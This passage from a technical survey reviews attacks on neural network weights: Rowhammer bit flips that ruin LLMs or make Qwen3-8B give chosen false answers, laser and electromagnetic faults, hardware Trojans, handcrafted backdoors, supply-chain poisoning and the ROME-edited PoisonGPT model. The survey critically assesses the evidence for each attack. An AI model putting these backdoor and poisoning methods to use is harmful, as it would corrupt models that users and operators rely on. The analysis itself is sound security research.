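The search in *SBFA* accepts a flip only if the new weight stays within the range of the other weights in its layer, because an enormous weight can crash the program. The attack therefore does its damage without the huge weights that ruined the floating-point classifiers in GPUHammer, and a defence that checks only for abnormally large weights would miss it.

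When Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen3-8B, one bit flip reduced the bfloat16 version's scores to 0% in reading comprehension, 2% in mathematics and 0% in trivia. After one flip, the 8-bit version still scored 29% in trivia.

Users would quickly notice a model that writes gibberish. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that keeps the language natural but makes answers wrong by suppressing their important words. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, this took 50 bit flips and left an 8-bit Qwen3-8B with scores between 3% and 9% on the same three tests. An operator who ran any standard test would still discover the damage.

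### A single flip in a downloaded model file

Yan and colleagues studied GGUF, a popular format that packs a quantized model into one file for use on personal computers and servers. They report that Rowhammer flipped one bit of a 4-bit DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights in about 32 seconds, and that accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%. If correct, this would be the clearest physical attack on a language model's weights, but there are several reasons to doubt the result.

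Yan and colleagues report an attack rate of 464, which they define as memory accesses per second. That is about 30 accesses in a 64-millisecond refresh interval, whereas published thresholds for bit flips in DDR4 are around 10,000. They also count more than 61,000 flips for a single target bit, although a cell that has lost its charge normally stays that way until something rewrites it. They don't specify the type of memory in their description of the experiment.

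The attack also requires more access than the paper's term "remote" suggests, because the attacker logs in to the victim's machine and runs a program there, which is ordinary co-location. Yan and colleagues state that this needs no administrator rights, but one of the methods they list for locating the weight in memory involves loading a module into the operating system's kernel, which normally requires them.

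It is also unclear how much of the damage in their other experiments came from single flips, because they selected 15 sensitive bits but describe applying flips in units of 500. The text and the results table also differ on which layers are most sensitive. The *SBFA* results make it believable that a single flip could ruin a model, but the claim that Rowhammer produced such a flip here needs independent confirmation.

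### Making a model give a chosen false answer

The attack in *TFL* changes a model's answers to selected questions and is designed to leave its other answers unchanged. Guo and colleagues chose two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. For Qwen3-8B, for example, their target answers were "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo".

The search computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight affects the probability of the false answers. It multiplies each gradient by the largest change that one flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range, and keeps the 100 best candidates. It then tries each one and picks the flip that best promotes the false answers without harming performance on unrelated text. It repeats this until the model gives the false answers or the number of flips reaches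 50. In the main experiments, the search covered only the last layer, which scores every possible next token.

| Model | Format | Flips | Reading comprehension afterwards | Mathematics afterwards | Trivia afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8-bit | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | bfloat16 | 14 | 54% | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8-bit | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
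| Qwen3-8B | bfloat16 | 3 | 71% | 85% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8-bit | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | bfloat16 | 7 | 67% | 68% | 51% |

All six attacks produced both false answers. The models still worked, but Guo and colleagues don't give the undamaged models' scores, so it is hard to tell how much the attack reduced the models' ability.

The attack needed more flips when the false answer was less probable to begin with. Before the attack, Qwen3-8B gave the tokens in "William Henry Harrison" an average probability of roughly 1 in 1,800, and one flip produced that answer. For "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question, the probability was about 1 in 5 million, and the attack took eight flips. Making the model give unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and lowered its mathematics score to 60%. A few flips can therefore push a model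 into a mistake it was already fairly close to making, but an arbitrary answer takes more flips and is easier to notice.

Other researchers have also used bit flips to remove a model's safety training, as Guo and colleagues note.

### How far the physical test of TFL went

Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on a machine with two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules and the same 2012 processor design as in DeepHammer. They found about 5.5 million flippable bits, half in each direction. They also tested an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. They do not report how often a complete set of flips succeeded or how the models scored after the hammering, so the table describes only the flips that the search selected.

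The DDR3 modules held 8 gigabytes in total, but an 8-billion-weight model in bfloat16 takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it could not have run entirely from that memory. The test supports the claim that Rowhammer can flip bits in a language model's weights in main memory, but it is weak evidence that such an attack would succeed against a working service.

A further difficulty is that several flips may have to fall in the same memory page. In the last layer, each token has its own row of weights, and in an 8-billion-weight model of this kind a row fills only one or two pages, so flips that promote the same word may be close together. If the memory profile covered all 8 gigabytes, about 80 pages would have a cell that could change a 0 to a 1 at a given position, but the chance that even one page had such cells at two given positions would be only about 0.3%. Guo and colleagues don't report where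 their flips fell, but they showed that the search still works when it has to avoid the last layer, with five flips in the bfloat16 Qwen3-8B and 17 in the 8-bit version. An attacker might therefore be able to spread the flips across pages.

### What the attacker has to know

Das, Guo and their colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can compute gradients on suitable text. Galil and colleagues need the weights but not gradients or data, while Almalky and colleagues use the weights of a public model of the same design instead of the victim's.

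| Attack | Model the attacker needs | Gradients | Sample inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search and DeepHammer | Exact copy | Recomputed for each flip | Real |
| Park and colleagues (ZeBRA) | Exact copy | Recomputed for each flip | Synthetic, made from the model |
| AttentionBreaker, SBFA and TFL | Exact copy | Yes | Real text |
| Sign-bit attack, one-pass version | Exact copy | Computed once | One random input |
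| Sign-bit attack, basic version | Exact copy | None | None |
| Invisible Hands | Public model with the same architecture | None | Any public text |
| GPUHammer | None, only the number format | None | None |

GPUHammer requires the least knowledge, but it relies on floating-point weights. The other attacks matter mainly for quantized models and for attackers who want to ruin a model without needing several attempts.

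### Reversing the signs of the largest weights

Galil and colleagues choose weights by size alone. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight w turns it into -w, a change of -2w. They assume that the gradients of a trained network are close to zero, so that the harm depends mainly on the curvature H, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves:

ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (-2w)² = 2Hw²

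Calculating H requires running the model. But if H is similar for all the weights in a layer, altering the largest weights does the most harm, and an attacker can find them by sorting the stored values. The one-pass version also runs the model once on random input to roughly estimate the gradient and curvature.

The attack normally considers only the early layers. This restriction matters in ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers. Reversing the largest weight in the whole network caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.13%, while reversing the largest in the first ten layers caused a drop of 93.9%.

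In image classifiers, the attack also reverses at most one weight in each filter, a small group of weights that detects a feature such as an edge. A second reversal in the same filter can partly cancel the first. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips caused a relative drop of 81%. A third flip in a filter already hit reduced the drop to 47%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%. DeepHammer similarly found that unplanned flips can undo some of the damage.

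Ten sign flips cut accuracy by more than 60% in most of the 48 ImageNet classifiers tested. Exceptions included ConvNeXt-Base, which lost 28% under the basic version of the attack, and EfficientNet-B7, which lost 25%.

For language models, Galil and colleagues used the same 50 mathematics problems and changed the weights in software. They searched either the first five blocks (groups of layers) or the whole model.

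| Model and accuracy before | Basic version, first five blocks | Basic version, whole model | One-pass version, first five blocks | One-pass version, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78% | 2 flips, 100% drop | 7 flips, 100% drop | 4 flips, 100% drop | Under 90% drop after 100 flips |
| Qwen3-4B, 86% | 30 flips, 2.3% drop | 14 flips, 100% drop | 28 flips, 95.3% drop | 4 flips, 95.3% drop |
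| Nemotron Nano 8B, 94% | 32 flips, 100% drop | 87 flips, 93.2% drop | 17 flips, 100% drop | Under 90% drop after 100 flips |

The largest of the three models needed the fewest flips. But the best part of the model to search varied between models, and an attacker who can't run the model can't find out which setting will work. On Qwen3-4B, restricting the basic attack to the early layers made it almost harmless. An attacker could try both settings on a copy of the model, but someone able to do that could probably also use a method that needs gradients. The basic attack is therefore less dependable than its best result suggests.

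### Damage from a part of the model that is rarely used

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The two sign flips, each in a different expert, reduced the model's accuracy to 0% even though most tokens don't use any given expert.

In a related case, Galil and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one weight in one expert. In the example they inspected, the model used the damaged expert for only 4.14% of tokens, and not for the first few words of its answer, but the answer was gibberish from the start. The model had used the expert while reading the question, and they suggest that the damaged intermediate results from the question then affected every later word. Simulated faults in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* showed that a flip directly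 in the cached results can spread in a similar way.

Exponent flips were more destructive than sign flips in all three language models. One chosen flip in the first five blocks reduced each model's accuracy to 0%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, even a flip in the exponent of a random weight reduced accuracy to 6%. This is a single result, but it suggests that GPUHammer's approach of flipping a bit in whichever weight lies on a weak memory cell could also work on large floating-point language models. Nobody has yet reported attacking such a model this way on a GPU.

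Galil and colleagues list several ways to change the weights, including malicious software with administrator rights and compromised firmware. An attacker with that much access could overwrite the whole model, so the main benefit of changing only two bits is that a small change is harder to trace. Needing only a few flips matters much more with Rowhammer, but the attacker would need suitable weak memory cells for these particular weights, and the experiments did not impose that restriction.

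### A public stand-in for a private model

Almalky and colleagues consider an organisation, such as a hospital, that keeps its model's weights and data private but discloses the architecture. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, finds positions where flipping a bit harms that model, and flips the bits at the same positions in the private model.

The search runs the public model on ordinary text and measures how widely the signals vary before and after each layer. It picks the layer where this spread changes most, which in Llama 2 7B is the second. Within that layer, it gives each weight the score

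I = |w| × ‖a‖

where |w| is the size of the weight and ‖a‖ is the overall strength of the input it receives. A weight scores highly if it is large and carries one of the outlier activations. The search then tries flipping the top bit of each high-scoring weight and keeps the flip that does the most harm.

Running a model takes less memory than computing its gradients. Almalky and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3 8B takes about 34 gigabytes, half of what a gradient search needs, although another comparison in the same paper shows an eight- to tenfold reduction.

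They searched with one public set of school science questions and then tested the damaged models on other tasks. These are the results for models with 4-bit weights.

| Model | Flips | Perplexity before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 13.8 → 665 | 39.5% → 23.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12 | 11.4 → 4,074 | 50.1% → 23.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 16.9 → 236,807 | 41.4% → 24.7% |
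| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 24 | 13.8 → 139 | 56.9% → 22.9% |

All four models fell to about chance level. The number of flips varied more between models of the same size than between the two sizes of Llama 2. When Almalky and colleagues repeated the search with other public texts, they found nearly the same weights. The choice of weights therefore depends mainly on the model, so an attacker doesn't need the victim's data.

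A version of the attack that steers the model towards answer C needs examples from the victim's task. Two bit flips raised its success rate from 25.3% to 100% in an 8-bit Llama 2 7B, though it is unclear from the paper's definition of success which wrong answers count.

The experiments provide much less support for the claim that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Almalky and colleagues simulated the flips in the same public models they had searched. They changed the test questions but did not report attacking a private or retrained model with different weights. Their method should work best if the victim has lightly retrained the same public model, since most of its weights would then be similar. Hong and colleagues found that many vulnerable weights in image classifiers stayed vulnerable after retraining. But there is no obvious reason why two models trained separately from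 different random starting points would have their most important weights in the same positions, even if their architectures are identical.

The attacker must also know where the private model's weights lie in physical memory and get the right pages onto weak cells. In DeepHammer, this required permission to read the victim's weight file, which would also let the attacker copy the weights. GPUHammer placed a model on weak cells without reading its file, but could not choose which weights landed there. Using the attack in *Invisible Hands* on a private model would require a way to place particular weights without read access to them, which Almalky and colleagues did not demonstrate.

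## Laser faults and circuits hidden in the hardware

Rowhammer works only on DRAM, and the attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model. Many small devices meet neither condition. A microcontroller in a car or household appliance typically stores its network's weights in flash memory rather than DRAM, and outsiders can't run programs on it. An attacker who gets hold of the device can instead disturb its chip with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. Someone who helps design or manufacture the chip can hide a circuit in it that later changes the weights or the calculations.

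### Five laser faults in a microcontroller

*DeepLaser* (2018) compares fault-injection methods by precision. Disturbing the supply voltage or the clock is the most basic method, an electromagnetic pulse can target one area of a chip, and a laser can flip a single bit. The first laser experiments on neural networks made an 8-bit microcontroller skip instructions in the activation functions, without changing the weights, according to Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. The attack took 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons.

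In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) targeted the weights themselves. They attacked an ARM Cortex-M3, a common 32-bit microcontroller, with 128 kilobytes of flash memory. It ran an 8-bit network with 620 parameters that recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy.

To read a bit from flash, the chip compares the current through a transistor with a reference level. Laser light adds to the current, so a stored 0 reads as a 1, while a stored 1 still reads correctly. The processor then computes with the wrong weight, but the flash still holds the right one, as *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* notes. To sustain the error, an attacker therefore has to fire the laser every time the network reads that weight.

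The layout of the memory limits which bits a laser can alter. Each 32-bit word holds four weights, and a laser spot held in one position affects the same bit of the same weight in every word, so it can reach only a quarter of the weights. Dumont and colleagues adapted progressive bit search to choose the most harmful bits within this limit, much as DeepHammer had done for the weak cells in DRAM.

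Five faults, affecting 0.1% of the network's bits, reduced accuracy to 39%. Ten reduced it to 25%, and further faults had no effect, so the network stayed above the 10% expected from random guessing. In an earlier test, the laser fired at every weight as it was read. The most damaging laser position caused 25 faults, which did slightly less damage than the ten chosen faults.

The equipment is a serious obstacle for an attacker. Dumont and colleagues milled away the chip's packaging to expose the silicon, and used an infrared laser bench with a camera and a motorised stage. They also had to find which laser position corresponded to which bit. They timed the shots using a signal they had added to the program on the chip, and an attacker might not be able to add one to a finished product. They present the work as a security evaluation, in which the tester knows the model completely and has full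 access to the device or to copies of it.

The network was also tiny, with 620 parameters compared with more than 11 million in ResNet-18. Dumont and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in extending the attack is the complexity of the microcontroller, not of the model. Simulated attacks on larger networks give this some support, but the laser results cover only small networks on one type of chip.

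An attacker might also use a laser to learn some of what a white-box attack requires. If forcing a bit to 1 changes the network's answers, the bit must have been 0. In a simulation on a network with 109,000 parameters, Dumont and colleagues recovered the top bit of 91.9% of the weights this way.

### Electromagnetic pulses through the packaging

An electromagnetic pulse can cause faults in a chip that hasn't been opened, but it is much less selective than a laser. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) mounted a commercial pulse generator on a converted 3D printer and held it over a 4-megabyte SRAM chip. SRAM is memory that stores bits in small circuits instead of as charge. The networks were larger than the chip, so the researchers loaded the weights in pieces.

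One pulse corrupted 6% to 7.5% of the bits in a piece, or at least two million bits. Floating-point versions of four ImageNet classifiers lost almost all their accuracy. In 32-bit weights, the pulse turned about 1.3% of the values, or some 13,000 per piece, into "not a number" (NaN). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through the network.

Integer weights can't take that value, and the 8-bit networks generally did much better. The 8-bit VGG-11 still scored around 70%, about the same as before the pulse, although changing 13 chosen bits had ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18. The pulse reached only a small part of VGG-11, by far the largest of the four networks, and did not target the most important weights.

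The memory faults in this experiment were physical, but Breier and colleagues read the damaged weights back and ran the network on an ordinary GPU, not on the attacked device. They did this to compare number formats without interference from other parts of a device, such as error correction.

Researchers have also attacked complete devices. Hommes and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which pulses corrupted weights in non-volatile memory and small networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy. They also describe an attack on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator, in which 21% of pulses caused misclassifications. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates measured on reprogrammable chips do not carry over directly to finished accelerators, because the fault-injection methods differ.

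Hommes and colleagues used a physical fault to trigger a backdoor in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks running on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The attacker first plants the backdoor in the model, for example through the supply chain. The network then behaves normally until a pulse or a voltage disturbance produces a particular pattern in its intermediate results. The attacker needs access to both the model before delivery and the device in use, but can choose when the wrong answer appears.

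### Weights duplicated on their way to the processor

Voltage faults don't always require physical access. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. If two customers shared one FPGA at the same time, they would also share its power supply. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) showed that one customer's circuit could then corrupt the other's weights as they moved from external memory to the processor.

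The attacker's circuit suddenly draws a great deal of power, which lowers the voltage and slows the transfer of data. The clock has a separate supply and keeps its normal pace, so a package of weights arrives late, and the receiver reads it twice, once in its own place and once in place of the next package. The original weights in external memory do not change.

Rakin and colleagues tested this on a single board, a ZCU104, set up to imitate a shared cloud FPGA. Duplicating one package ruined MobileNetV2, the design that had needed only two bit flips in DeepHammer. Duplicating 20 packages out of 23 million made ResNet-50 misclassify every test image of an ostrich. Depending on the attacker's circuit, 59% or 85% of attempts produced the intended fault.

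For the ostrich attack, the attacker needed sample images, the network's output for each one, and the times when weights were being sent, but did not need to know the model's architecture or weights. The search tested faults on the victim's running network and kept the most harmful, using hundreds of trials for each fault it kept. An operator might notice the errors before the search finished. A larger limitation is that cloud companies did not let customers share an FPGA simultaneously at the time, as Rakin and colleagues acknowledge, so they demonstrated an attack on a service they expected to appear later.

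### An accelerator that swaps 30 weights

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the damage. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a Trojan that replaces weights inside an accelerator while the network runs.

Researchers added a hardware Trojan to the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design that runs on an FPGA. An accelerator's own memory is too small for a whole network, so it fetches the weights in pieces. The Trojan stores a short list of memory addresses and replacement weights. When the accelerator fetches data from a listed address, the Trojan substitutes its own values before the calculation begins. The model file and the copy in main memory both stay correct, so a signature check on the file would not reveal the attack.

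The target was a VGG-16 network that recognises German traffic signs. With the Trojan active, a stop sign bearing the trigger pattern was meant to be read as a right-of-way sign. Since the Trojan has to store every replacement, Warnecke and colleagues looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. Their search minimises

L(x, stop) + L(x + T, right of way) + λ‖δ‖₁

over a set of stop-sign photographs x. L is the loss for the stated answer, T is the trigger, and δ is the set of changes to the weights. The last term penalises the total size of the changes, and λ sets how heavily. The search changes only weights in the last layer.

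Penalising the number of changed weights, rather than the total size of the changes, produced a backdoor with two altered weights instead of seven. But those two changes were so large that they changed the range of the weights, and with it the quantization step. After conversion to 8 bits, 43,739 stored values differed from the original, far too many for the Trojan to hold. With the penalty on total size, only seven values differed after conversion.

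Those seven changes produced the intended answer on 90% of triggered images before quantization. Quantization weakened the effect, so Warnecke and colleagues replaced more weights on the accelerator. With 30 replaced weights, the trigger worked on 78.15% of images, and the success rate levelled off at about 83% from 40 replacements onwards. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, almost the same as for the quantized network without a backdoor.

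The paper gives the share of changed parameters as 0.069%, which matches the share of the last layer's roughly 44,000 weights. VGG-16's convolutional layers contain another 14.7 million weights, so the share of the whole network is closer to 0.0002%. The circuit made the accelerator 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

The trigger was fairly conspicuous, covering 6.25% of the picture. Shrinking it to 1% raised the number of weight changes needed (before conversion to the accelerator) from seven to 617. Keeping the number of changes small therefore requires a larger trigger, which would be harder to hide on a real road sign.

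Warnecke and colleagues ran the backdoored network on a working board, so their evidence is stronger than that of most research on Trojans in neural network hardware. However, they loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive those weights after manufacture, and the experiment did not include one. The researchers expect the design to carry over to such chips because some, such as Google's TPU, have a similar architecture.

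### Earlier designs that altered the calculation

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered the operation of chosen neurons without changing the weights. When those neurons receive the values produced by one chosen input image, the Trojan circuit changes their output, and the error carries through to the network's classification. All other test images kept their original classification.

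According to the paper's abstract, altering 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of an MNIST network was enough to produce a chosen wrong answer. The results table, however, lists 0.03% for any wrong answer and 0.39% for a chosen one. The layer has 5,880 neurons, so these percentages correspond to about two neurons and about 23. Clements and Lao calculated these effects in software and only outlined the circuits.

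They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and every weight before the chip is made. This would be realistic if the designer built the weights permanently into the chip. But most accelerators run whatever model their owner loads, which often doesn't exist yet when the factory makes the chip.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, avoided this requirement by putting the Trojan in the memory controller, which handles all traffic between the accelerator and its external memory. The Trojan checks the inputs for a special geometric image and, when one arrives, sets part of the network's intermediate results to zero as they pass through the controller. The attack requires no knowledge of the model, because zeroing enough results will disrupt almost any network.

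Zhao and colleagues emulated the damage in PyTorch and found that setting values to zero in every convolutional layer reduced accuracy by more than 90% relative to its original level. They estimated that the Trojan took up 0.088% of the memory controller's area, using synthesis, in which software translates a design into logic gates without manufacturing a chip.

### Trojans added by a compiler, and in two parts

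Attackers can also tamper with the software that generates the hardware. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an accelerator for an FPGA. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) modified FINN so that it adds a Trojan to the accelerators it produces. The attacker needs control of the compiler but no access to the user's model or training data, because the user supplies the model later.

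After a set number of images, the most damaging version adds a large amount to one category's score for every image. This is a hardware form of the single bias attack that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is just as easy to notice. On a working PYNQ-Z1 board, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, and the CIFAR-10 network's fell from 84.19% to 10.00%. Ahmed and colleagues also tested milder versions, the weakest of which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

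In *HAMLOCK* (2025), the attacker edits the model's weights and adds to the chip a small circuit that compares a few bits. The attacker needs full access to the model and must be able to tamper with the chip during design or manufacturing. Unlike the Trojan in *Evil from Within*, this attack leaves altered weights in the model.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) applies a combined attack to language models. The attack's circuit added four lookup tables and six flip-flops, the basic logic and storage elements of an FPGA, and raised estimated power use by 0.07%. These figures come from synthesizing an open-source design for a toy model with about 260,000 weights, so they don't show how the attack would perform on an accelerator for a commercial language model.

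An attacker may also be able to misuse a protection the designer added. Logic locking makes a chip work correctly only with a secret key, to prevent unauthorised copying. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) found wrong keys that mainly reduce accuracy on one category. In the largest network tested, one such key cut accuracy on the chosen category by 74% and on the others by 1.7% on average.

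### Access to the supply chain

Few companies make a whole chip themselves. A typical designer buys finished blocks, such as a memory controller, from outside suppliers. An integrator combines them, and a separate factory manufactures the chip. One dishonest participant is often enough to compromise it. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a supplier could deliver a tampered block, a designer could alter the design files, an outsider could intercept them in transit, or the factory could change the circuit before production.

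| Trojan | Where the attacker could add it | Knowledge of the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Factory or supplier of a circuit block | Architecture and weights, before manufacture | Software simulation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Supplier of the memory controller | None | Synthesised circuit, effect emulated in software |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Designer, supplier or factory | Architecture and weights, but only after delivery | Working FPGA |
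| Ahmed and colleagues | Compiler that generates the accelerator | None | Working FPGA |

The two attacks that require no knowledge of the model can make it fail but can't plant a precise backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues' attack can, but the attacker needs access twice. They must add the dormant circuit before or during manufacture, then reach a device in use, extract its model and load the replacement weights. In a car, the second access might happen in a workshop or through a remote update. The attacker doesn't need the training data, and the researchers made their backdoor with 30 photographs of stop signs taken in their own city.

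Warnecke and colleagues consider these demands realistic for states and multinational corporations. An attacker who can already extract a car's model and update its chip might find it easier to replace the model file. The Trojan is worth the extra effort mainly when the owner checks that file, or when the attacker wants to put a dormant circuit in every vehicle and activate only a few.

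## Weights edited before the model is delivered

An attacker who can edit the model file before the user receives it avoids most of the difficulties of attacking memory or chips. They don't need to profile memory, share a machine with the victim or open a device. They can set any number of weights to any values, test the result and try again, and the changes are permanent.

However, a buyer can test an edited model before using it, whereas Rowhammer damages a model that is already in service. Someone who downloads an image classifier with a published accuracy of 76% and measures 10% will discard it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* points out that after a few bit flips in memory, a victim may notice the drop in accuracy and suspect an attack but have trouble finding its source. A ruined file is easier to diagnose because it fails in the same way on every machine.

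An attacker who edits a model's file gains little by degrading it openly, because the buyer would probably notice when testing it. Most published attacks plant a backdoor and keep ordinary accuracy close to the original. Degradation is practical when it affects only inputs the buyer is unlikely to test, or when it starts after the test. The clearest examples are models that work normally until the user quantizes them.

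### Backdoors built by hand

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label, so the network learns to connect the two. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can skip the training and edit the weights directly. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a model, but the method also works on a downloaded public model. The attacker has the whole model and a few suitable images, and doesn't need the training data.

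The method uses units that contribute little to the network's normal work. Using about 100 images, the attacker switches off one unit at a time to find which ones the network can work without. Among these, the attacker picks those that already react slightly differently when the trigger is in the picture. The attacker enlarges the weights leading into these units, which widens the difference layer by layer until the units respond almost only to the trigger. The attacker then connects them strongly to the chosen category's score. In the deeper networks, the attacker also adjusts the trigger to suit the network.

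Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (pictures of house numbers) and PubFigs (pictures of public figures' faces).

| Network | Images | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Checkerboard | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Checkerboard | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | Checkerboard | 89% | 88% | 100% |
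| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet | PubFigs | Watermark | 98% | 99% | 99% |

In every reported combination, the trigger worked on at least 96% of images and accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points. These figures exclude failures, because the paper gives no result where a trigger didn't suit the images or where neither hand editing nor poisoning worked. For ResNet18 and the face network, the paper reports only one of the four triggers.

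Hand editing needed much less data than poisoning. On CIFAR-10, editing reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. Editing took a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the face network.

### Many small changes, or a few large ones

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, looked for a backdoor that keeps every weight close to its original value. Their training minimises

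L = loss(M′(x + T), target) + λ × loss(M′(x), M(x))

where M is the original network, M′ the altered one, x an ordinary input and T the trigger. The first term rewards the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The second rewards agreement with the original network when it is absent. After each training step, the method pulls back any weight that has moved by more than a limit ε.

In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.78% of images with ε at 0.01, and clean accuracy fell from 91.48% to 89.76%. Making the changes smaller, with ε at 0.002, cut the trigger's success rate to 18.11% and lowered clean accuracy further, to 86.82%.

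Garg and colleagues describe the average change as very small, which fits their text classifiers better than their image classifiers. In a film-review classifier, the changes under the 0.01 limit added up to 0.16% of the total size of the weights. In ResNet-20 they added up to 9.2%, compared with 10.9% without the limit. The attack requires the original training data, which the publisher of a public model may not have released.

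Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, changed far fewer weights, replacing them entirely. They separately trained a very narrow network to give a large output when the input contains the trigger and almost none otherwise. They then wrote it over an equally narrow path through the victim network, disconnected that path from its neighbours and connected its output to the score of the chosen category. In VGG-16, the replaced path makes up less than 0.05% of the network.

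The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights, because any path of the right shape works. Qi and colleagues were considering malware that rewrites model files on users' devices without analysing each one. An attacker who already has the file can read the weights, but still benefits because one prepared path fits every model of the same design.

| Network | Images | Trigger success (median) | Accuracy lost (median, percentage points) |
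|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The trigger almost always works, but the loss of accuracy depends on the network's spare capacity. VGG-16 has wide layers and loses hardly any accuracy. A buyer who compared the altered MobileNet-V2's accuracy with the published ImageNet score would notice a loss of more than 13 points. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less stealthy on small networks. They also found that printed triggers worked in photographs of real scenes, for instance on a T-shirt or behind a beer glass.

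Many users retrain a downloaded model for their own task, which can erase a backdoor. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin retrained their edited networks for five passes over a set of clean images, and the backdoor's success rate fell by at most about 11%. They accept that retraining for long enough always works, since it eventually amounts to training a new network.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, designed a backdoor to survive further training by the buyer. Their attack, TransTroj, alters the model so that a picture containing the trigger has nearly the same internal representation as pictures from a target category, such as dogs. If the buyer later trains the model to recognise dogs, the new classifier labels pictures with the trigger as dogs too. The attacker needs at most ten reference pictures of the target category and no knowledge of the buyer's data, but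 has to guess a category that the buyer will use. In tests on four pre-trained models and six later tasks, the success rate was close to 100% on most tasks.

### One false fact in GPT-J

In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited a language model to give one false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company started from GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI (Huynh and Hardouin, *PoisonGPT*). The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon.

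They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing single facts in a language model. ROME finds a weight matrix that helps the model recall the fact and adds a calculated update to it, which alters many weights at once. Guo and colleagues planted false answers with a few bit flips, but an attacker who holds the file doesn't need to keep the number of changes that small.

Huynh and Hardouin published the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", so that careless users might mistake it for the original. They did not break into EleutherAI's account. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but no mention of the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after their company admitted that the model was malicious.

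The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, so a false fact about the moon would hardly affect the score. They report no test of general knowledge. Their company was also preparing to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Still, a buyer can't check every fact a language model might get wrong, and an attacker can choose one that no standard test includes.

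### Image classifiers that fail when quantized

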